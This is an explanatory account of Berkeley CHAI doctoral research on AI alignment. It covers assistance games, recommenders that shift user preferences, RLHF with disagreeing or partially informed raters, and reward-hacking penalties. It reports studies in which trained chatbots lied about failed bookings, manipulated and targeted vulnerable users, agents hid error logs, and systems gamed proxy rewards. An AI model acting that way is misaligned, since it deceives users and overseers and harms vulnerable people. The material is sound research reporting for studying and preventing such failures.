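# PhD students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2020 to 2025: their research and where they went

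## The students and their first projects, 2020 to 2022

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, researches AI safety, the problem of building artificial intelligence that reliably benefits people. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, leads the centre. It opened in August 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). Its doctoral students in the early 2020s included Scott Emmons, Micah Carroll, Cassidy Laidlaw, Niklas Lauffer and Erik Jenner.

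These students inherited CHAI's view that the usual approach to AI is flawed because it gives a system a fixed objective and assumes that the objective is correct. According to CHAI's *Research*, any first attempt to write human values as a formula is "bound to be wrong in important ways", and nobody knows a formula that a powerful system could safely pursue. CHAI's alternative is a system that is uncertain about what people want, learns it from them, and defers to them because it is uncertain.

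### Rewards, feedback and assistance games

Most of the students' work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function gives a numerical score to what happens, and training adjusts the policy to make the total score as high as possible. But the agent maximises the score its designers wrote down, which may differ from what they wanted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

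Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the handwritten score with people's judgements of a model's outputs, often made by picking the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* explains that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT collect data for this purpose. It also warns that such a model learns to win the approval of whoever gives the feedback, and that a capable enough model might do so by deception.

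Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors made a more ambitious proposal in 2016, the assistance game, which they called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a hidden quantity, θ, that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts out knowing only how likely each value is and must infer θ from what the human does. Both gain when the robot understands the human better, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without the designer having to program either behavior.

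The paper's example shows why teaching matters. A person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person very slightly prefers paperclips. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot initially thought all values of θ equally likely and then sees two paperclips, it will conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. So the person should give up 0.04 to gain 3.2. A robot that assumes people always act as if nobody were watching will misread people who are trying to be helpful.

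Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best pair of policies needs to depend only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. This makes the game far easier to solve than a general game with hidden information, though still not easy. Laidlaw and his co-authors noted in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that earlier work had mostly handled about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds, with tasks such as collecting lemons. Researchers are still developing the framework. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn good policies over many rounds.

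### The students and their advisers

Emmons was the first of the five to start. His research fellowship began in 2019 and Russell was his adviser, according to the Krell Institute's profile, *Scott Emmons*. CHAI's directory, *Our People*, gives the starting dates for the other four. Carroll and Laidlaw began in autumn 2020. Carroll's advisers were Russell and Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who studies human-robot interaction. The directory lists no adviser for Laidlaw, but Dragan or Russell co-wrote most of the papers from his Berkeley years listed in ML Anthology's *Laidlaw, Cassidy*. Lauffer started in 2021 under Russell and Sanjit Seshia, and Jenner in 2022 under Russell.

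Several other students appear in the same papers or worked on related problems. Russell advised Rachel Freedman (2019) and Johannes Treutlein (2022), and he and Claire Tomlin advised Anand Siththaranjan (2021). Jiahai Feng arrived in 2023.

CHAI is a centre within the larger Berkeley AI Research Lab (Russell 2023, *Progress Report*) and has no fixed roll of members. Neither Seshia nor Tomlin is on its faculty list, and Jenner did research there while still a master's student in Amsterdam. The directory doesn't reliably show who has left. It still lists Carroll as a current student, but according to MATS's *Micah Carroll*, he is at OpenAI, on leave from his doctorate.

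### Recommender systems that change what people want

Carroll's first major project as a doctoral student addressed a limitation of the standard assistance game, which treats a person's preferences (θ) as fixed. Real preferences change, and the system that serves a person can cause some of that change.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the software that picks items for a user's feed. Older recommenders mostly chose whatever the user was likely to engage with now, but companies had begun to use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the long run. A recommender trained this way can raise engagement by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content exists for them. By the usual measures, this is a success even if the user's original preferences have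 vanished.

The first step was to predict such a preference shift before deploying a recommender. Carroll and his co-authors represented a user's preferences at each moment as a list of numbers, u, and an item as another list, x. The user's engagement with the item is the product of the two, uᵀx. A company can't observe u directly, but it has a log of the sets of items it showed and the choices users made. The researchers trained a neural network to take such a history and output a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. To train it, they assumed that users choose more engaging items more often, used that rule to turn the predicted preferences into predicted choices, and compared those with the choices in the log. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it pick the next set of items, drew a simulated choice from the network, added that choice to the history,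 and repeated the process.

Then they needed a way to tell which shifts are bad. They did not try to define a harmful shift, but chose two "safe" ones and treated distance from them as a warning. The cruder option is no shift at all, where the user keeps their initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning how preferences would evolve if the user saw randomly chosen items, which approximates having no recommender. To measure distance, they compared how engaging the user finds the items chosen under the new recommender with how engaging the same user would have found those items with the safe preferences. A large gap means that the recommender has led the user to enjoy things they would not otherwise have enjoyed.

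The penalty subtracts these gaps from ordinary engagement, which leaves a weighted sum of three scores for the same items, based on the user's current, initial and natural preferences. In the experiments, the three scores had equal weight, and the recommender was trained to maximise their sum.

All the users were simulated, because the researchers needed to check their estimates against true preferences, which no real dataset contains. The simulated users followed a model from economics and drifted towards preferences likely to bring more engagement. The researchers generated 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each and trained the network on 7,500 of them. On the other 2,500, it predicted preferences nearly as well as a method with full knowledge of how the users worked. The next results come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with exact scores.

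| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The second row is worrying because the long-run recommender got the most engagement by steering users toward one region of preference space. The content those users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their earlier preferences. The myopic recommender had a milder version of the same effect, so banning long-term planning would not have removed the problem.

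The penalised recommender in the last row was trained on the same sum that appears in the final column, so it was almost certain to score best there. Its loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which a company that depends on engagement would notice. In a harder test, they trained the recommender entirely on the learned model of users and then scored it on the "true" ones. It reached 15.52, against 3.36 for a long-run recommender without the penalty, which is good evidence that the method can work without access to anyone's real preferences. However, the learned model had put the unpenalised recommender at 7.17, more than twice its true score. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it overrated the one whose faults were most important to detect.

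The researchers raise most of the larger reservations themselves. They built the simulation so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do. The method also relies on an assumed rule for how people choose. It penalizes every unfamiliar shift, including good ones, such as when a user discovers a new interest through a recommendation.

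### People who make the same mistake every time

Laidlaw's early work was about another weakness in the founding idea. To learn what people want by watching them, an AI needs a model of how their wants lead to actions, and that model must allow for their mistakes.

The standard model, Boltzmann rationality, treats human errors as random and independent of one another. It gives each possible course of action a probability proportional to exp(β × total reward), where a higher β means a more rational person. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a person who walks to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. The goal of reaching the office is already given to the model, so these observations don't change its prediction, and on the fifth day it still predicts route B with high confidence. A human observer would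 predict route A, because people repeat errors out of habit.

To fix this, Laidlaw and Dragan applied the same formula to whole policies instead of single courses of action. A policy π gets a probability proportional to exp(β × J(π)), where J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. A policy covers what the person does in every situation, including when the same situation recurs, so each observed action is now evidence about which policy the person has. The distribution over policies is the starting belief, and behaviour revises it through ordinary Bayesian updating. After four days of route A, policies that favour route A have gained most of the probability.

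Computing it is hard because the set of all policies is enormous. The paper used a neural network that takes the current situation and a list of random numbers, so that each list yields a different policy. Training rewarded both high scores and variety among the policies. A second network then learned from thousands of episodes generated by the first to predict the next action from everything that came before it. The method required no human data if the reward function was known.

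They tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a kitchen. Carroll had helped turn the game into a research benchmark before he began his doctorate, and they took the test data from his team's recordings of pairs of people playing. In all three kitchen layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted human moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate recordings of other human players, and it adapted to each person within a single game of under three minutes.

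The result on prediction is strong, but the evidence on cooperation is weaker. When Laidlaw and Dragan trained artificial partners using their model, the partners did consistently better than those that relied on Boltzmann rationality, but the teammate in these trials was a program that imitated people. Partners with a memory of the teammate's earlier moves did little better than partners without one. That is odd if the aim is to adapt to the individual, and Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

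This matters to CHAI's programme mainly for learning rewards, because a model that cannot explain people's behaviour even when given their goal is unlikely to infer the goal from that behaviour. In Overcooked the goal, making soup, is already known. The researchers expected their model to help infer unknown goals too, but left testing that to later work.

### The turn to chatbots

The other early projects were also about the foundations of reinforcement learning. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) tried to make a reward function readable by searching for the simplest one that would lead to the same best behaviour. In grid worlds, this worked well on simple rewards that they had deliberately obscured, but rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed hard to read, probably because the learning had gone wrong.

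Emmons worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot experiment. In *RvS* (2021), Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues found that a plain two-layer network, trained to predict which action in the log went with a given outcome, could compete with far more complicated methods, though it was comparatively weak on logs of random behaviour. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), a response published within months, argued that such methods fail in environments where chance plays a large part.

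None of these projects involved a chatbot. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the abstract of his talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, describes a "phase shift" in AI research priorities after the release and calls RLHF the key method behind the system's capabilities. RLHF had been one of several techniques for teaching simulated robots, and it was now shaping a product that the public used.

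The students' publications changed soon afterwards. In ML Anthology's list for Laidlaw, RLHF first appears in a title in 2023, in a paper with Siththaranjan. Scott Emmons's papers on the same site covered planning, offline learning and team games up to 2022, but by 2024 they were mostly about attacks on language models and the ways RLHF can go wrong. The lists don't show why the topics changed, and some of the interest in human feedback was older, since Laidlaw and Russell had published on learning preferences in 2021.

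Carroll took his earlier question to chatbots. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed them with social media and advertising as areas where manipulation was a concern. In October 2024 he gave a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, about what happens when reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to get a thumbs-up from its users.

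## Human feedback, manipulation and deception, 2023 to 2024

RLHF can only be as good as the judgements it learns from. In four papers between December 2023 and November 2024, CHAI students and their co-authors studied what happens when the people giving those judgements disagree, can't see everything the AI did, or have preferences the AI can change.

### Raters who disagree

A company that uses RLHF usually pools comparisons from many people and trains a single reward model on all of them. The model receives the two answers and which one was preferred, but not who chose it or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

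Their main theorem shows that when judgements conflict, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison with the others. The score doesn't depend on how much anyone gains. Suppose 60 of 100 raters gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40 gain 10 from B and nothing from A. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, but the average benefit is 0.6 for A and 4.0 for B.

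The paper's example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. That spares most users a small annoyance, but the rest may never learn how they could afford college.

Borda count can differ from majority rule because an answer's score also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose 60 raters gain 10 from answer A, 1 from B and nothing from C, while the other 40 gain nothing from A, 2 from B and 1 from C. A has by far the highest average benefit and beats each rival 60 to 40. But B beats C every time and A 40% of the time, an average of 70% to A's 60%, so the reward model ranks B first.

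Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Comparisons do give the correct ranking if hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and similar for every answer. Pell Grants don't meet that condition because they matter enormously to some users and hardly at all to others. The researchers also caution that average benefit is not always the better target, because it can give control to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

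Their remedy, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model output a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. It predicts that answer A beats answer B with probability Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training fits these predictions to the raters' comparisons. A categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. Answers that divide the raters get a wide range, and a cautious developer can rank answers by the bottom of the range instead of the middle.

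To test this, the researchers used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on both halves together, without labels showing which half each comparison came from. They then tried the models on "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, and counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

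| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, pooled data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, pooled data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, pooled data, ranked by the lowest 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious ranking cut the jailbreak rate by almost half and lowered accuracy by two points. The caution accounted for all of the improvement, since the categorical model without it did worse than the standard one. The test covered only the reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave. The impossibility proof also still applies to the method. It can flag advice about Pell Grants as contentious, but developers can't rely on it to measure how badly some students need that advice.

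### Evaluators who can't see everything

Even a single evaluator with consistent preferences can mislead training. ChatGPT's users don't see the web pages it reads before it answers, but they rate the answer anyway. This is called partial observability, because the evaluator sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Lang was visiting CHAI from the University of Amsterdam, and he, Foote and Emmons did the core research, with regular feedback from Jenner.

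Under partial observability, RLHF maximises how good the AI's behaviour looks to the evaluator, which the paper calls J_obs, instead of how good it is, J. The evaluator can err in either direction, so the paper tracks the average overestimate and the average underestimate separately. It defines two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the reference policy, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
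- **Overjustification:** the policy is worse than the reference policy, but the evaluator underestimates it less. The AI has given up something of value to make a good impression. The paper's analogy is a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The central theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If the policy that RLHF favours is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not the one RLHF favours, then the RLHF policy must show at least one of the two failures. This follows because the gap between J_obs and J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The RLHF policy looks better than the truly optimal policy but is actually worse, so its gap must be larger. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate, a lower average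 underestimate, or both.

In the paper's example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only a log, and the agent can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages. The outcome is worth 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, 11 if it also installs CUDA, −4 if the CUDA installation fails and the log shows it, and −5 if the agent hides the failure. With a 50% chance of success, an honest attempt is worth 3.5 on average and an attempt that hides errors is worth 3.0. If an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped early or hid a failure, they value a hidden failure at −2, the average of 1 and −5. The attempt that hides errors then appears to be worth 4.5, more than the honest one, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors.

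A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this but can cause the opposite problem. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure will value stopping at −4.4. An honest attempt will probably fail, but it averages −2.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to make the attempt, because the error in the log at least shows that the agent hid nothing.

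Designers who know exactly how the evaluator forms beliefs can correct for them. They can then recover the true total reward from the feedback, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, but only if no other reward function would produce the same feedback. In the paper's notation, Γ turns a reward function into total rewards for whole sequences of events, and B turns those totals into what the evaluator expects after seeing the log. The condition is ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}, which means that any change to the reward function that changes the totals also changes what the evaluator expects.

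The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback determines only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that heavily rewards suppression would fit the data just as well. A similar example, in which the agent can give up some reward to produce a longer log that proves its success, meets the condition. Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four small experiments, while ordinary RLHF never found it. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck because, under their theory, the feedback was still ambiguous.

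The correction is far from practical use because nobody has a full model of what a human evaluator believes. The theorem concerns the best possible policy given unlimited feedback, so it shows the direction in which training changes a chatbot's behavior, but not how much a real chatbot's behavior will change.

### Preferences that the AI can change

Deceptive inflation doesn't require the AI to intend anything. Many accounts of manipulation do, and in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* Carroll and colleagues sorted those accounts by four elements:

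- **Incentive:** influencing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off.

The paper doesn't require all four, and says there is no consensus definition. It comes closest to requiring covertness, which distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and from coercion, where they know about it but don't accept it. Deception is a special case of manipulation. People can also be manipulated with true statements, for example by telling a nervous traveller about recent plane crashes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) used the same accounts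 of intent and covertness in discussing European AI law.

Harm is the hardest element to define, because it is unclear whose standards to use. Carroll's 2022 work on recommender systems avoided this question by choosing "safe" preferences as a baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) addressed it directly in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asking which preferences an AI should serve if a person's preferences change and the AI can change them.

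They extended the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of possible world states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can be good by one reward function and bad by another. The AI's actions can affect θ as well as the world.

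For example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates the theories, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and each one after that scores +100. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead. The paper compares eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximise and finds a fault in each.

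| Notion | What counts | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at each moment | Rewards shifting people towards wants that score higher, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's view at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person's view at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
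| Natural-shift reward | The views the person would have developed without the AI | Can't help people improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, with no effect on how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
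| ParetoUD | Only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The fault in initial reward is the least obvious, since an AI that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. The paper illustrates it with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

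Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already resemble some of these notions. Recommenders trained to maximise long-run engagement are closest to real-time reward. Standard RLHF for chatbots is similar to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. No planning horizon is safe, because short-sighted systems have less scope for slow manipulation but miss the long-run harm of clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

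The examples are tiny, and finding faults in eight notions doesn't prove that others would fail too. The better argument is that mathematics alone can't settle which influence is legitimate. When the researchers keep the numbers in Bob's case but change the story, the same influence can seem desirable. A rule based only on the numbers must treat both cases alike, so someone has to make a moral judgement that isn't in the model. More data about people wouldn't solve this, since the analysis already assumes full knowledge of their preferences and how they change.

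### Training a chatbot for approval

The theory predicted that a system rewarded for approval would learn to influence the people who give it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this on a language model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Marcus Williams, who shared first authorship with Carroll, was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

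The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another copy of it, told to take the user's perspective, rated its replies from 1 to 10. One of the four settings used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for the ratings instead. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the former and away from the latter, then repeated the process.

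Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- **Therapy:** users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to give it. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her idea of taking medication from work to sell was "a clever one".
- **Booking:** the booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which is deceptive inflation in practice.
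- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- **Politics:** the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour. That is least plausible for therapy, so the researchers made most therapy users reward good advice and a minority reward encouragement of harmful habits. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and to give everyone else good advice.

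The profiles described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it learned to single them out even faster when the only clue was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. When the opening message contained no clue, the chatbot had to identify susceptible users from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. These follow-up tests used an even mix of the two groups.

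The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions said that users couldn't see the errors. Public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language also missed much of the problem. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently on them than it had before training.

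One objection is that no real people took part. A language model playing a user may reward things that people wouldn't, and the researchers admit that some settings were contrived. They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it is, and that the 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important. If a few real users reward harmful answers, training can find those users. They add that repeated experiments on real people would be costly and perhaps unethical, and that Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made models better at misleading real human evaluators. This is a good answer to the claim that such behaviour couldn't happen, but a weaker basis for predicting what will happen in real products, where thumbs-up ratings are sparse and noisy and vulnerable people may be harder to recognise.

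Some evidence from a real product came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests and small user trials had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Its launch checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

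The GPT-4o episode confirms that real users' approval can help make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, and that a developer's usual tests can miss it. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also isn't evidence of the more worrying results, the lies about hidden actions and the targeting of a few vulnerable users. GPT-4o's flattery was widespread enough for users to notice within days, but a chatbot that behaved badly with only 2% of users would be much harder to catch.

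## Reward hacking, assistance games and a chess network, 2024 to 2025

The chatbot that reported failed bookings as successes earned high ratings but served its users badly. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want, while doing worse on the true objective. Laidlaw worked on a way to limit the damage. He also worked on assistance games, in which the system has to infer the true objective. Jenner and Emmons studied the internal workings of a chess network to find out whether it plans ahead.

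### When a good proxy goes bad

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short journeys but reward average speed, which seems sensible because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The cars learn to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway speeds up and the average rises, but the drivers on the ramps remain stuck.

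The paper defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, which here is ordinary driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The first condition excludes rewards that were poor from the start. Rewarding cars for going slowly would also lengthen journeys, but people wouldn't call that hacking. Under the second condition, a mediocre result isn't hacking if it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

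The correlation breaks down because optimisation leads to situations that the reference policy rarely visits. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so ordinary traffic is no guide to what average speed means when cars do. The main theorem limits how much harm this can do:

(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_π₀)) ]

Here R is the true reward, R̃ the proxy, π the new policy and π₀ the reference policy. J(π, R) is the average reward R that π earns, with later steps counting for less. σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and r is the correlation between them. The occupancy measure, μ, is how often a policy visits each combination of situation and action. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much two occupancy measures differ. It equals the ratio of the new policy's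 visits to the reference policy's for each combination, averaged over everything the new policy does, minus 1. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. The bound holds because the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward can account for only a limited amount of the gain if the new policy stays close to the reference policy.

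This suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². RLHF already penalises departures from a reference policy, but it compares the two policies' action distributions (the probabilities they give to each action) using a measure called KL divergence. Laidlaw and his co-authors recommend changing both the distributions being compared and the measure.

They prefer occupancy measures because small changes in actions can add up. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes almost the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An occupancy measure includes those glucose levels. They also proved that almost no penalty based only on action distributions can give a similar guarantee. For a chatbot that answers once, the two approaches are equivalent, so the difference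 matters mainly for agents that take many steps.

They prefer chi-squared divergence because it penalises behaviour that is rare under the original policy more heavily. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between a behaviour's probability under the new policy and under the original, so behaviour that is 1,000 times as common under the new policy counts as about 7. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio minus one, so the same behaviour counts as 999.

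Occupancy measures are too large to calculate directly in realistic problems, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output to estimate the penalty. They tested the method in the traffic and insulin simulators and two other settings. In one, a policy chose lockdown levels in a simulated COVID-19 outbreak, and the proxy reward left out the political cost. In the other, they trained a chatbot on a small reward model and treated a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

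| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

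Policies trained without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy in every setting. The new penalty did best for insulin, where it closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, while the usual penalty closed none of it. In the pandemic setting, the new penalty closed 11%. For the chatbot, its advantage over the usual penalty was smaller than the variation between training runs. The researchers didn't train the chatbot on its "true" reward because they found that enough optimisation could hack that reward too.

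These figures also make every method look better than it would in practice, since each uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Designers who only have a proxy can't choose the strength that way, although the new penalty worked across a wider range of strengths.

The larger limitation is that the method needs a good reference policy. Improving on a bad one guarantees little, and the penalty for departing from it discourages radically better policies. That may be why the pandemic result was so far from what training on the true reward achieved. Estimating r also requires true scores for at least some of the reference policy's behaviour.

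Some current models still cheat often. In "Frontier Hazard Tracker" (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan found that agents' cheating rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### An assistant that doesn't know the plan

In an assistance game, the AI has to infer the person's goal instead of pursuing a fixed proxy for it. *AssistanceZero* used a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with about ten in earlier work. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point for each mistake.

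Laidlaw and his co-authors first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It failed because the assistant guessed wrong most of the time early on and so learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which plans by simulating many possible sequences of moves. This planning, called tree search, requires knowing what each move leads to and how good it is. In an assistance game, a move's result depends on what the person does next, and how good it is depends on a goal the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both.

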